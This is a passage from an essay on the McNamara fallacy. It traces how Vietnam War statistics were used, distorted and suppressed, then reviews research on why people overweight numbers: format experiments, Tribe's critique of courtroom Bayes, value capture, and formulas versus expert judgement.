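
McNamara had faced unwelcome statistics before. In May 1962 he told the reporter Neil Sheehan that every quantitative measure showed the United States winning. Moïse writes that officials at that time paid most attention to two ratios, one comparing the two sides' losses of personnel and the other their losses of weapons. McNamara and General Paul Harkins, Westmoreland's predecessor at MACV, pressed more conspicuously than other officials for statistics that showed progress.

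The challenge came from the State Department's Bureau of Intelligence and Research (INR), which was tiny compared with its rivals. Prados writes in *State Department Intelligence in the Vietnam War* that in the early years INR had a single analyst for South Vietnam, a post that Louis Sarris held. On 22 October 1963, INR's director, Thomas Hughes, sent Dean Rusk a memorandum called "Statistics on the War Effort in South Vietnam Show Unfavorable Trends".

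The abstract, which the State Department's *Editorial Note* reprints, reported that Viet Cong casualties, weapons losses and defections had been falling since July, while Viet Cong attacks and other incidents had been rising. It said the government's military position might have slipped back by six months to a year. The bureau admitted that the statistics were "neither thoroughly trustworthy nor entirely satisfactory", but they were the military's own. According to *The Trouble With Diem*, part of a review INR completed in 1969, the analysts had used only figures that came from MACV through the Pentagon's intelligence agency.

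Less than three weeks before the memorandum, McNamara and General Maxwell Taylor had returned from Vietnam and told President Kennedy that the military campaign had made great progress. The memorandum infuriated McNamara, who asked Rusk to make sure that nothing like it happened again. In *A Retrospective Preface Thirty-five Years Later*, Hughes recalls that McNamara and the Joint Chiefs of Staff recommended a reprimand for the bureau, if not dismissals. Rusk promised McNamara that the bureau would consult the Pentagon in future, but told Hughes that he would always defend its right to an independent judgement.

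Despite McNamara's reputation for relying on numbers, Pentagon officials answered the memorandum's statistics with an appeal to morale, objecting that the confidence and fighting efficiency of the South Vietnamese forces had risen. INR responded with a report that a South Vietnamese deputy corps commander feared that up to 80 per cent of his troops might desert.

This hardly fits the McNamara fallacy, because McNamara had the sort of figures he usually trusted and tried to stop the people who were reporting them. By December he was admitting that the war was going badly, and he stopped pressing for cheerful statistics, though Harkins kept up the pressure until he left in June 1964. *Pentagon Papers Part IV C 1*, from the secret history of the war that McNamara later commissioned, notes that MACV's report for 1963 showed downward trends in almost every area.

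McNamara may not have had to change his mind much. *The Fall of 1963*, which draws on newly available documents, argues that he was never optimistic about Vietnam in private, although he did not think all intervention was bound to fail. If so, his anger in October may have been less about what the figures showed than about who was circulating them.

### How the enemy shrank in 1967

The drop of about 60,000 in MACV's estimate of enemy strength between September and October 1967 followed months of argument. By early that year, MACV's intelligence officers knew they were seriously undercounting guerrillas, militias and political personnel. In May their chief, Major General Joseph McChristian, was ready to issue new estimates that would have roughly doubled the count of political personnel and raised the figures for guerrillas and militias by more than half. Moïse writes that Westmoreland, worried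 about how the press, Congress and the president would react, blocked the change and ordered another review.

The CIA pressed for higher figures at a series of conferences that summer. MACV's analysts, under pressure from their superiors, presented numbers they believed were too low, and one of them later published an account called "Being Ordered to Lie". Even the lowest numbers they could justify added up to well over 400,000, but the press had been given 297,000. McChristian's successor, Brigadier General Phillip Davidson, told his officers that headquarters would not accept a total above that. Westmoreland and his deputy, General Creighton Abrams, suggested leaving out the militias.

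There was a reasonable case for listing militias separately. A villager who stands guard two nights a week is not much like a regular infantryman, and a total that counts them equally is hard to interpret. But the generals' concern was how the media would react to a higher total, and the pressure to keep numbers down soon spread to categories everyone agreed should count. In August, Davidson told his officers that the figure for combat strength "must take a steady and significant downward trend". He added that he was convinced this reflected the enemy's true state, so he may have been fooling himself as well.

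MACV's estimate for 31 January 1968, just as the Tet Offensive was beginning, showed 55,744 men in North Vietnamese units in the South. By July, its intelligence officers had admitted that the figure should have been 93,501, so they had missed about 40 per cent of these troops. Moïse thinks that officials might have taken warnings of an offensive more seriously if MACV had acknowledged the build-up.

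Westmoreland and the CIA knew that Westmoreland's own intelligence chief had wanted higher figures, but the press and the public did not. The White House was partly informed. The CIA's *Vietnam Statistics Sep-Dec 67* (1967), a file of memoranda, lists a White House meeting on 17 November to review "the Vietnam data problem". But when MACV first raised its estimate of North Vietnamese troops after Tet, it apparently did not send the White House the report.

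### Asking the Vietnamese

The RAND Corporation, a research organisation that did a great deal of work for the US military, later tried to measure Lansdale's "x-factor", the feelings of the Vietnamese people. Its Viet Cong Motivation and Morale Project sought to learn why people fought. Moïse's bibliography at Clemson University describes the project as a huge collection of in-depth interviews with former members of communist organisations, mostly defectors but also some prisoners. The obvious weakness was that defectors are a poor guide to the commitment of people who stayed.

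By 1970 MACV was also surveying rural opinion through its Pacification Attitude Analysis System. Its *Pacification Attitude Analysis Systems* (1970) includes a report for that September that charts trends in rural attitudes and has questions on security, politics, development, high prices and the government's economic performance. The Systems Analysis office passed the results on to its readers. Thayer lists articles including "What the Vietnamese Peasant Thinks", from early 1971, and one on how the 1972 communist offensive had affected attitudes.

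By then the Americans were leaving. They had 536,100 military personnel in Vietnam at the end of 1968, 334,600 at the end of 1970 and 24,200 at the end of 1972. Officials could learn something from the surveys about the government they were leaving behind, but the surveys came years too late to affect the choice of attrition as a strategy.

Who asked the questions also mattered. According to *Implementing the Village System*, South Vietnamese government inspectors went into hamlets incognito in the last years of the war, without Americans, and asked people about taxes, the draft and corruption. They often heard much criticism of the government, but the surveys could not make officials act on it. Komer complained that the Americans had never vigorously used their leverage over the leaders in Saigon, who used their own weakness as leverage far more effectively.

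### McNamara's private doubts

On 18 December 1965, President Johnson asked McNamara whether it was true that, whatever they did militarily, there was no sure victory. "That's right," McNamara replied. "We have been too optimistic." Daddis took the title of his study from this exchange. Two months later, at Honolulu, McNamara helped set the attrition goal.

Philip and William Taubman write in *McNamara at War* (2025) that McNamara urged Johnson to send large numbers of ground troops and soon afterwards concluded that the war was unwinnable. In an interview in Stanford University's *Examining Robert McNamara's double life* (2025), Philip Taubman says that by April 1966 McNamara was telling John McNaughton, his closest adviser on Vietnam, that he wanted to order the troops out "so bad that I can hardly stand it". McNamara stayed in office for another 22 months, advising Johnson to moderate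 the war and seek a settlement while carrying out Johnson's orders to expand it.

According to Taubman, McNamara stayed because he felt loyal to the president, believed that a North Vietnamese victory would spread communism, and feared that his resignation would encourage Hanoi. None of these reasons depends on the body count. His analysts told him in their May 1967 study of attrition that the strategy could not work as it stood, but he had lost faith in the war more than a year earlier.

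Many other officials shared his doubts. Hughes describes officials who were "hawks by day and doves by night", and who often didn't know how many of their colleagues felt the same way. In mid-1966 a 250-page CIA study found that the communists' will to persist was undiminished. Richard Helms, the agency's director, recalled in his memoirs that Johnson said he secretly agreed with those who wanted to get out, but that the Kennedys would have torn him apart for it.

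Memoirs like these call for some caution, since it is convenient to remember doubting a war your side lost. The evidence about McNamara is better, because the Taubmans could use a secret diary that McNaughton kept in 1966 and 1967, before anyone knew how the war would end.

### Which fault did the most harm?

One way to compare the four faults is to imagine correcting each of them and ask which decisions would have changed.

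By Moïse's account, honest reporting by every officer would have made the total less accurate, because it would have removed the invented deaths and left the unseen ones uncounted. Westmoreland would still have believed in the crossover point. But many civilians in the Mekong Delta might have lived if officers had not needed high body counts for their careers. The corruption of the count, a case of Goodhart's law, explains much of the killing but not why attrition failed. Askonas argues that the count would have stayed useful if MACV could have collected it in secret.

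If nobody had suppressed anything, Congress and the public would have had a truer picture in 1967, and the Tet Offensive might have been less of a surprise. It is less clear that the men at the top would have acted differently. McNamara had accepted by the end of 1963 that the war was going badly, yet he argued for escalation in 1965. Suppression is close to the opposite of the McNamara fallacy, because it means disregarding things that somebody has measured. Collecting more data does not prevent it, because the people in charge can suppress the new data too.

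Attrition failed mainly because it rested on a wrong theory of the enemy. Even with honest counts and complete candour, the strategy would have failed as long as the enemy could choose when to fight and replace its losses. Analysts discovered this by counting, which weakens the claim that Vietnam proves numbers can't explain a war.

Yet the theory erred partly by omission. Attrition could work only if Hanoi would give up at some level of losses, and nobody had a number for that level. The planners acted as if they could reach it, which amounts to Yankelovich's second step, assigning an arbitrary value, even if they never wrote the value down. The CIA's study of the communists' will to persist addressed this question, but it came out months after McNamara and Rusk had set the goal.

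The other omissions fit the fallacy to different degrees. American officials said from the start that villagers' loyalty mattered, and they eventually surveyed it, so it would be unfair to say they thought it unreal, but they chose a strategy that took little account of it. The clearest case is the treatment of civilian deaths in the delta. Anyone who asked could have got a rough measure from the Ben Tre hospital records, but Ewell's superiors promoted him based on other figures.

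## Why do people give less weight to what has no number?

People give less weight to what has no number partly because numbers are easier to compare and partly because calculations can only include numbers. Numbers are also easier to defend to people who distrust the decision-maker. These causes often act together, but each can act alone. Someone choosing a bicycle at home doesn't have to justify the choice to anyone, but may still favour the one with the better numbers. A civil servant who thinks the figures leave out what matters may follow them anyway, because an auditor will ask for the reasons behind the decision.

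### Numbers are easier to compare

*Does counting change what counts?* (Chang, Kirgios and colleagues, 2024) reports 21 experiments with more than 23,000 participants. In each, people judged options that involved a trade-off, such as a cheap hotel with a modest rating and a better one that cost more. The researchers showed one attribute as a number and the other in words, symbols or bars, and chose at random which attribute got the number.

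In the hotel experiment, one hotel cost $100 a night and was rated 3 out of 5, while the other cost $400 and was rated 5. When participants saw the price as a number and the rating as a row of stars, 33.0 per cent chose the expensive hotel. When they saw the rating as a number and the price as a row of cash symbols, 51.6 per cent chose it.

That comparison shows that the format mattered, but not what people would have chosen if both attributes had been presented in the same format. Another experiment tested this by asking 2,000 people which of two software engineers they would promote. One engineer had a 95 per cent chance of advancing through the ranks and a 70 per cent chance of staying with the company. The other had an 80 per cent chance of advancing and a 90 per cent chance of staying. Some participants saw phrases instead of percentages, such as "almost certain" for 95 per cent and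 "likely" for 70 per cent, with a key that gave the percentage for each phrase.

| What participants saw | Share who chose the engineer more likely to advance |
|---|---:|
| Both attributes in words | 32.7% |
| Both attributes in numbers | 27.9% |
| Advancement in numbers, staying in words | 44.2% |
| Advancement in words, staying in numbers | 21.8% |

The share choosing the first engineer was about twice as high when only advancement had a number as when only staying had one, although everyone had the same facts. Whether both attributes were in words or both in numbers made no significant difference.

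The effect also appeared when real money was at stake. In one experiment, participants hired a worker and earned five cents for each trivia question that worker had answered correctly. They saw candidates' scores in a maths game and a game about angles, and the maths score was the better guide to trivia performance. Participants who saw the angles score as a number earned about two cents (6 per cent) less than those who saw the maths score as a number. In another experiment, 602 American adults in a nationally representative sample each decided which of two charities would receive a dollar. When the financial score was a number, 56.0 per cent chose the charity that did better on it, compared with 25.9 per cent when the score for culture and community was the number instead.

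Chang and colleagues tested whether people take a number as a hint that somebody thought the attribute important. But about three-quarters of participants said cost mattered more than travel time in choosing a restaurant, whichever of the two had the number. The researchers also tested whether participants were careless or unsure what the words meant. According to the *Supplementary Materials for “Does counting change what counts?”*, the effect persisted when participants had to wait ten seconds before answering, and when they were given keys that translated words into numbers.

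Ease of comparison mattered. The researchers asked 2,000 people to choose between two proposals for a park, one better for the community and the other more efficient. Only one of the two qualities was given in numbers. Some people saw easy scores, 75/100 and 25/100, while others saw the same proportions as 51/68 and 23/92. With the easy scores, 84.1 per cent chose the more beneficial park when benefit was in numbers, and 75.0 per cent chose it when efficiency was. With the awkward fractions, the shares were 72.7 and 78.4 per cent, so having a number no longer helped a quality.

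People who described themselves as comfortable with numbers were more susceptible to this bias. Actual skill with numbers, measured with a four-question test, made no detectable difference. Choosing reviewers who are good with numbers is therefore unlikely to remove the bias, and choosing those who are most comfortable with numbers might make it worse.

These experiments probably don't capture the whole problem, because every attribute had a definite value that participants could read off a bar or look up in a key. There is no such key for how a bicycle handles or whom a villager supports, so these are harder to compare than phrases such as "highly likely", and people may neglect them more. Chang and colleagues also suggest that the bias might reverse where people find numbers distasteful, as in moral decisions or the choice of a romantic partner, but they didn't test this.

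People sometimes give a number less weight than a quality that has no number. In *The Evaluability Hypothesis*, Hsee (1996) asked 116 students to imagine shopping for a second-hand music dictionary. One dictionary had 10,000 entries and looked new. The other had 20,000 entries and a torn cover. According to Read the Sequences, an online collection of essays on reasoning, students who saw only one dictionary offered an average of $24 for the small, tidy one or $20 for the large, torn one. Students who saw both side by side offered an average of $19 for the small one and $27 for the large one. The $4 gap when students saw only one dictionary could have been chance, but the reversal when they saw both was much too large for that.

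Here the students who saw one dictionary neglected the attribute that had a number. They had no idea how many entries a music dictionary ought to have, so 20,000 meant little to them, but they could see that a torn cover was a defect. Hsee calls an attribute easy to evaluate if people can judge it without comparing options. In a later experiment, Hsee (1998) found that people who saw only one set of dinnerware valued a set of 24 intact pieces more highly than a set that contained the same 24 pieces, seven more intact ones and a few broken ones.

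People can give a number more weight when they know the range it falls in. In *Preference Reversals Between Joint and Separate Evaluations of Options*, Hsee, Loewenstein and colleagues (1999) asked 294 students to rate a fictional university applicant from 0 to 10 based on her score on an exam they had never heard of. When the students knew nothing about the range of scores, her average rating was 5.13 if she had scored 1,100 and 5.84 if she had scored 1,400. When they knew that 1,100 was the worst possible score and 1,400 the best, the average ratings were 3.04 and 8.30.

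The two lines of research fit together, because the participants choosing hotels could judge the numbers they saw. They knew that prices ran from $100 to $500 and ratings from 1 to 5. People seem to rely on whatever they can most easily judge to be good or bad. Official figures are usually easy to judge because they tend to come with a target or last year's result. A general could compare one month's body count with the previous month's, but he had no such benchmark for a village's loyalty.

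Pay can make people more likely to mistake a measure for what it represents, an error called surrogation. In two experiments in *Lost in Translation* (Choi, Hecht and Tayler, 2012), managers were most prone to surrogation when their pay depended on a single measure of the company's strategy, and less prone when it depended on several. One likely reason is that measures can give conflicting results. A manager whose customers give high survey scores but stop coming back will find it hard to believe that the survey score is customer loyalty. *Strategy Selection, Surrogation, and Strategic Performance Measurement Systems* (Choi, Hecht and Tayler, 2013) found that managers were also less prone to surrogation if they had helped choose the strategy, perhaps because they remembered what the measure was for.

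### A calculation has no place for what has no number

In April 1971, six months before Yankelovich's speech, *Trial by Mathematics* (Tribe, 1971) described something very like his fourth step. Tribe, a Harvard law professor, summed up a familiar syndrome as "If you can't count it, it doesn't exist". He called the problem "the dwarfing of soft variables", meaning that people who use a mathematical method tend to include whatever it can most easily handle, and that the result then looks complete.

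Tribe was answering a proposal by the legal scholar Finkelstein and the statistics teacher Fairley that jurors use Bayes' theorem, a rule for revising a probability in light of new evidence. In their example, a man is accused of killing his girlfriend with a knife. A palm print on the knife resembles his, and such prints occur in one case in a thousand. Before hearing about the print, a juror thinks there is a 25 per cent chance that the man did it.

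In 4,000 cases like this, the accused man would be the killer in 1,000, and Finkelstein and Fairley assume that the print would match his in all of those. In the other 3,000, somebody else would be the killer, and that person's print would match the accused man's by coincidence in three. The print would therefore match in 1,003 cases, and the accused would be the killer in 1,000 of them, so the juror should now be 99.7 per cent sure that he is the killer.

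Tribe noticed that this leaves out two possibilities. A killer might wear gloves or wipe the knife, and someone might frame an innocent man by leaving his knife at the scene. Suppose each has a probability of 10 per cent. The print now matches in only 900 of the 1,000 cases in which the man is the killer. It also matches in about 303 of the 3,000 cases in which he isn't, 300 of them because someone framed him. The juror should be only about 75 per cent sure (900 out of 1,203).

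The formulas show where the difference comes from. If p is the juror's starting probability and f is the frequency of such prints, Finkelstein and Fairley's answer is

p / [p + f(1 − p)]

Tribe adds g for the chance that a killer leaves no matching print, and F for the chance of framing:

(1 − g)p / [(1 − g)p + (f + F)(1 − p)]

When g and F are zero, the second formula becomes the first. A juror who uses the first formula therefore assumes, knowingly or not, that nobody ever frames anyone.

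Framing accounts for almost all of the fall from 99.7 to 75 per cent, since gloves alone would barely change the answer. Tribe chose the 10 per cent figures only as an illustration and had no evidence about how often people are framed. If the chance of framing were one in a thousand and killers always left prints, the answer would be 99.4 per cent, and leaving framing out would do little harm. But a juror cannot tell from the first formula whether framing is likely enough to matter.

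The Harvard professor Howard Raiffa pointed out to Tribe that he had needed mathematics to show how much the omission mattered. Tribe agreed, and explained that he objected to the formal use of such calculations at trial, not to mathematical analysis in general. He also allowed that a professional body with enough skill and time might overcome the tendency to neglect soft variables. But he thought a jury given figures for only some of the important considerations might well make more mistakes than a jury given no figures. The palm-print example shows how this could happen, but not how often it does.

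Even a correct calculation would address only whether the man used the knife, and a murder charge also depends on what he intended. A judge could remind the jurors about intent, but Tribe expected them to keep looking back at "that imposing number on the board".

Tribe's point about the formula doesn't depend on his evidence from real trials, which is mixed. In a Californian robbery case, a prosecutor multiplied invented probabilities and told the jury that there was one chance in twelve million that a random couple would match the witnesses' description. The jury convicted. The state's Supreme Court overturned the verdict in 1968, partly because the jurors could not put a number on the chance that the witnesses were mistaken or the robbers disguised, and so might give the prosecutor's figure too much weight. Tribe also cites the 1899 trial of Alfred Dreyfus, a French officer whose judges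 supposedly fell for nonsensical mathematics about his handwriting. Kaye shows in *Revisiting Dreyfus* that critics exposed the errors at the time and that the mathematics did not lead the judges to convict.

The same thing can happen in an ordinary office memo. Suppose a council officer has to assess a plan to replace a village library with a weekly van. She adds up the three effects she can put a figure on.

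| Effect of closing the library | £ a year |
|---|---:|
| Savings on staff and building | +90,000 |
| Cost of the van | −30,000 |
| Residents' extra travel | −20,000 |
| Net benefit | +40,000 |

On page three, she writes that many older residents meet at the library and that she could not put a monetary value on this. If the meeting place is worth m pounds a year, the net benefit is 40,000 − m. The total in her table is right only if m is zero, which she neither wrote nor believes. A committee then ranks twenty proposals by net benefit, and her note on page three doesn't affect the ranking.

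The missing figure also puts a councillor who wants to keep the library at a disadvantage in the debate. If she names a sum for its value as a meeting place, her colleagues can call it invented, but without one she has nothing to set against £40,000. The councillors who want to close the library never have to defend valuing the meeting place at zero, because none of them proposed that figure. Westmoreland's crossover point similarly left out the recruits that a killing might produce.

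All of this can happen without psychological bias. The people choosing between two engineers saw both attributes and gave one too much weight, but even a fair-minded committee member can't give the meeting place any weight if they read only the bottom line of the memo.

### Figures are easier to defend

Officials also have reasons to prefer such memos to a plain statement of what they think. The historian Theodore Porter argues in *Trust in Numbers* (1995) that officials and experts turn to strict rules and figures when other people distrust them. A profession under suspicion can't justify a decision just by saying that it takes experienced judgement, as a profession with a secure reputation can. It needs reasons that outsiders can check.

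One of Porter's main examples is the US Army Corps of Engineers, which builds dams and flood defences. Its methods for comparing costs and benefits became stricter and more uniform as railways, power companies and rival agencies challenged its projects. French state engineers also made calculations, but their position was more secure and they could rely more on their own judgment.

Surfing Complexity's *Book review* (2024) describes a continuing conflict between professionals, who ask for trust, and the public, who sometimes demand to see their reasons instead. The reviewer links this to the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen's essay "Transparency is Surveillance", about how the demand for transparency pushes experts towards reasons that non-experts can follow. The council officer may know from years of visits that the library is the only place where some residents talk to anyone. That is a good reason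 to keep it open, but an auditor can't easily check it.

But the public often has good reason to want figures, because outsiders can't always tell whether an official who relies on judgement is being wise or favouring a relative. The monthly hamlet ratings in Vietnam, despite their faults, were a sensible response to that problem. Still, officials don't always lose credibility by admitting that they use judgement. *In Numbers We Trust*, a review of Porter's book in Issues in Science and Technology, observes that people in environmental risk assessment openly debate the values and assumptions behind their calculations, and that this strengthens the field.

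Porter's account covers officials who privately disagree with the figures they use. Nguyen's idea of value capture explains how they might stop disagreeing. Value capture happens when people with rich and subtle values enter a setting that offers a simplified version of those values, usually a number, and the simplified version comes to dominate their reasoning.

*Value Capture* (Nguyen, 2024) describes a relative who went on a long European holiday with two friends who wore Fitbit step counters. She had looked forward to operas and long dinners, but her friends wouldn't go to the opera because it involved too few steps, and they cancelled dinners when they hadn't reached their daily step goal. Nguyen guesses that they never consciously decided that steps were more important.

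The other examples in *Value Capture* include school rankings, grade point averages and citation rates. Nguyen argues that crisp measures have an advantage both when people reason privately and when they justify themselves to others. A historian might enter the profession out of fascination with medieval villages, then learn that citations impress the people who decide on promotions. Citations also make it quicker to decide what to work on next. After some years the historian may choose topics by their likely citations even when no promotion is at stake. In an interview quoted by Daily Nous' *Value Capture in Philosophy* (2026), Nguyen says that "the simplified version takes over". His book *The Score* (2026) develops the idea further.

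Value capture differs from surrogation because it doesn't require confusion about what the measure means. John and Shelley may have known that 10,000 steps and a good holiday are different things. Nguyen also excludes people who choose a measure as a proxy, monitor it and adapt it in light of their fuller values, such as a walker who counts steps all week and goes to the opera on Saturday.

Nguyen supports the idea with examples and argument, so it is hard to say how common value capture is. It can also be hard to recognise from outside. John and Shelley, for example, may have had a health scare and reasonably decided that walking mattered more than opera. Nguyen worries that people can take their values "off the shelf" and skip the difficult work of deciding what they care about.

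### What a careful reviewer could avoid

Suppose the library memo reaches a councillor who reads every page, knows the village and wants to do right by it. She is fairly well placed to avoid value capture, because she can treat the £40,000 as one consideration and keep asking what the council is trying to achieve. If Choi and colleagues' findings apply to councils, having helped to set the council's aims would also make her less likely to mistake the figure for the public good.

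The tendency to favor what is easy to compare is harder to avoid. In the experiments, it persisted even when people had to pause, when real money was at stake, and when they had a complete key to what the words meant. She could ask the officer to describe every effect in words, since people choosing between the engineers made much the same choices whenever both attributes were in the same format. The tendency might also be weaker in someone who knows the subject well and has weeks to decide, but the experiments can't establish this because most were surveys that took two or three minutes.

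Whether she notices what the total leaves out depends on what she knows. She has seen the older residents at the library, so she would have noticed they were missing from the table even without page three. An equally careful and kind colleague from the other end of the county might think the same table was complete.

Even if her own judgement were perfect, she would still have to persuade the committee and answer the auditor, and her care wouldn't change what they accept as a reason. She might argue for the library and lose, or expect to lose and say nothing. Her colleagues could all privately agree with her and still vote to close it if each expects someone else to ask for a figure.

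## When is it reasonable to leave out what cannot be measured?

It is reasonable to leave a factor out of a decision when including it would not change the choice. In forecasting, leaving factors out can even improve accuracy. Since the 1950s, psychologists have compared the predictions of simple formulas with those of experienced professionals, and the professionals have seldom been more accurate.

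### Formulas against experts

Paul Meehl, an American psychologist, reviewed early comparisons of two methods of prediction in his 1954 book *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction*. *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures* (Grove and Meehl, 1996) describes both. In the clinical method, people think over the facts of a case, perhaps discuss them with colleagues, and reach a judgement. In the mechanical method, they put the facts into a fixed procedure such as an equation. Across 136 studies comparing the two, the mechanical method almost always did as well or better.

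Grove, Zald and colleagues (2000), in *Clinical versus mechanical prediction*, pooled studies of human health and behaviour and found that mechanical predictions were on average only about 10 per cent more accurate than experts' predictions. Depending on the analysis, they were substantially better in 33 to 47 per cent of the studies. But experts are expensive and an equation costs almost nothing to use, so there is a case for the equation even when the two are equally accurate.

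Even a crude equation can predict better than a committee's judgment. Dawes (1979), in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making*, describes an attempt to predict how highly the psychology faculty at the University of Oregon would rate its graduate students. He took each student's entrance exam score, undergraduate grades and a rating of how selective their college was, put the three on a common scale and added them up. The sum had a correlation of 0.48 with the faculty's later ratings, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. The admissions committee's own ratings had a correlation of 0.19.

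The committee's figure is uncertain because Dawes could use only 23 of the 111 students to calculate it. The committee had also admitted everyone in the sample, so the figure doesn't reflect how well it rejected weak applicants. But Dawes found the same pattern elsewhere. The figures below are correlations with the actual outcome.

| What the judges predicted | Average judge | Formula copying the judge | Random weights | Equal weights |
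|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Whether psychiatric patients were neurotic or psychotic | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.30 | 0.34 |
| Students' first-year grades (judges in Illinois) | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.60 |
| Students' first-year grades (judges in Oregon) | 0.37 | 0.43 | 0.51 | 0.60 |
| Later faculty ratings at Oregon | 0.19 | 0.25 | 0.39 | 0.48 |

Researchers copied each judge with a formula that applied the judge's usual weight for each measure to every case. The copies did better than the judges, probably because people are inconsistent. For example, a judge who has just read a brilliant file may mark the next one down. Formulas with random weights did about as well as the copies or better, so the judges' weights added little beyond knowing which measures counted in someone's favour.

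Apart from the Oregon committee, these judges saw only the measures that went into the formulas. Their results show that people are bad at combining numbers, but do not show whether people notice useful things that the measures leave out. Dawes has less evidence on that question, mainly the committee's 23 students and a 1954 study of interviews.

The philosophers Bishop and Trout conclude that experts would sometimes do better to defer to a formula that a clever eight-year-old could calculate, though finding the formula takes some expertise. Dawes agrees, and cites a study in which doctors examined biopsies from 193 patients with Hodgkin's disease, a cancer. The doctors' overall ratings of severity did not predict how long the patients lived. A formula combining the features they had recorded did predict it, but only a doctor would have known which features to record.

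### Why a few measures are often enough

Another of Dawes's formulas predicts whether a couple is happy by subtracting how often they fight from how often they make love. Among 42 couples in Missouri, all 12 unhappy couples fought more often than they made love, but only 2 of the 30 happy ones did. Harford (2026), in *The surprising power of simple predictions*, warns that researchers should ask about happiness before the counting starts, since the tally itself may cause a crisis. In a later study, a participant saw the totals and decided to divorce.

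The formula leaves out money, children and kindness. But people who are unkind to each other probably fight more and make love less, so it partly accounts for kindness anyway.

Suppose, for example, that three applicants have marks out of ten for grades and for an exam: 9 and 8, 7 and 6, and 5 and 5. Their order stays the same if either mark is given double weight or ignored. The order can change only when one applicant beats another on one mark and loses on the other, and there are few such cases if the two marks tend to rise together.

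Suppose two qualities X and Y matter equally, vary by the same amount, and have a correlation of r. Ranking by X alone then has a correlation of √((1 + r)/2) with the true total, X + Y.

| Correlation between X and Y | Correlation between X alone and the true total |
|---:|---:|
| 0.8 | 0.95 |
| 0.5 | 0.87 |
| 0 | 0.71 |
| −0.5 | 0.50 |

Disagreements about weights matter even less. Dawes points out that X + 2Y and 2X + Y have a correlation of 0.80 when X and Y are unrelated, even though the weights are reversed.

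The worrying case is the bottom row of the table, where options that do well on X tend to do badly on Y. Someone who ignores Y in that case misses much of what they need to know. For instance, one library van may cost less than another because it makes shorter stops, which leave residents less time to talk.

Trade-offs like this are especially common on a shortlist, because nobody shortlists an option that is worse in every way. In 1974 the Denver police wanted a new bullet, and civil liberties and minority groups objected that it would cause worse injuries. Two researchers, Hammond and Adelman, asked the policymakers what they wanted from a bullet. They then had ballistics experts rate the candidates on stopping power (how well they stopped people from firing back), likelihood of serious injury and danger to bystanders. Weighting the three equally, they chose a bullet that beat the existing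 one on all three, and the city adopted it. But for eight of the bullets, no other candidate was at least as good on both stopping power and injury and better on one. Among those eight, more stopping power always meant a higher likelihood of serious injury, so the choice depended on the weights.

### What unchecked judgement can hide

There is also a political argument for counting, because a judgement that nobody else can check may hide prejudice or self-interest.

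Dawes once overheard a young woman complaining that a university had rejected her on mere numbers, without an interview. "How can they possibly tell what I'm like?" she asked. He thought they couldn't, and that an interview wouldn't have helped. Her grades reflected three and a half years of work for many professors, whereas an interview might last half an hour. He also worried about exceptions, because a committee that admits someone with a low score for a special talent must reject someone with a higher score who may have a talent that nobody looked for.

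People can also mistake a prejudice for experience. Dawes borrows the example of a waiter who thinks certain customers tip badly, serves them carelessly and gets the small tip he expected. An interviewer who prefers people from his own sort of school can call that preference a feel for character. A formula may be no fairer. Dawes's own formula gave points for attending a selective college, which probably helped applicants from richer families. But anyone who read it could see the points and object.

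Alain Enthoven, the economist who ran McNamara's Systems Analysis office, met the same problem among senior officers. In a 1980s American Heritage interview, *Why the Military Can’t Get the Figures Right*, he compares admirals to doctors who think their work is too important for anyone to ask what it costs. Air Force leaders had spent their careers making bombers fly higher, faster and farther, and they wanted another one, the B-70. Enthoven's side preferred missiles in submarines, because a surprise attack could destroy bombers on the ground. He also recalls that Westmoreland didn't want a scientific evaluation of his military operations, just as many surgeons don't want one of surgery.

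Enthoven was defending his own record, and people can hide their interests behind calculations too. The economist John Kay describes a British scheme for assessing transport projects that requires a value for people's time in 13 activities, both today and in 2053. He argues that analysts have to invent so many inputs that they can choose ones that give the answer their employers want. The political argument therefore supports using numbers that outsiders can check, rather than guesses about 2053.

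### The Pentagon's analysts and a critic at RAND

Enthoven and his former aide K. Wayne Smith defended their office's work in *How Much Is Enough?* (1971). Systems analysis, as they practised it, meant estimating each option's cost and effectiveness before choosing one. One of their standard arguments used a curve that plotted the number of targets a missile force could destroy against the money spent on it. The curve rose steeply and then flattened, because the first missiles would already have destroyed the worthwhile targets.

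McNamara's analysts often replaced a bad count with a better one. According to Time's book review *Too Little McNamara?*, the Army used to compare NATO with the Warsaw Pact by counting divisions one to one, although American divisions had more firepower and support. Enthoven's office counted men, tanks and guns instead and found the two sides roughly equal. Leaving the matter to military judgement would have meant relying on the count of divisions.

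In a Pentagon defence of quantitative analysis, quoted in Acquisition Talk's *Can we do away with judgment/intuition in systems design?* (2020), the speaker calls it "quantitative common sense" and says that no significant military problem will ever be wholly open to it. Each part that analysts can quantify removes some uncertainty. Measuring what can be measured is Yankelovich's first step, which he thought was fine as far as it went.

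In *A Critical Assessment of Quantitative Methodology as a Policy Analysis Tool*, Strauch doubted that people stopped there. He was a defence analyst at RAND and thought quantitative methods were a useful aid to judgement. Mathematics can fully represent some problems, such as the path of an artillery shell. He called others "squishy", meaning that any exact version of them fails under close questioning.

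His example was the question of what forces the United States needed to deter a nuclear war. Analysts had made it look exact by asking instead how much damage a force could inflict on the Soviet Union. Enthoven's curve has the same weakness, since it can show that another hundred missiles would destroy few extra targets, but not how much destruction Soviet leaders would risk.

Strauch also described how disclaimers fail. The analyst lists the assumptions and says that the customer must weigh other factors, much as the council officer did on page three of her memo. The customer then treats the result as fact in public but discounts it in private. Strauch called this a charade and thought it harmful because people debate in the terms of the calculation and find everything else too awkward to raise. In time, an institution may rely on a description of its problems that most of its members know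 is inadequate. He admitted that the amount of harm could not be established objectively, and his evidence was mostly his own experience.

Strauch answered the demand for objectivity by distinguishing two meanings of the word. A conclusion is objective if anyone can check the facts and logic behind it, and an analyst is objective if he approaches the problem without prejudice. In the natural sciences the two usually go together. On a squishy problem, an analyst who accepts only what outsiders can check has to ignore much of what he knows, and Strauch considered that a prejudice in itself. He preferred the open-minded analyst. But a general who wants more bombers also believes he is open-minded, and outsiders can't easily tell him from an analyst who really is.

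### What a forecast cannot settle

The prediction studies do not resolve this dispute, because they all test predictions of an agreed outcome. In one that Dawes discusses, 43 bank loan officers looked at the accounts of 60 firms and judged which 30 would go bankrupt within three years. On average, they classified 44.4 of the firms correctly. Ranking the firms by the ratio of their assets to their liabilities alone got 48 right, and only nine of the officers did better.

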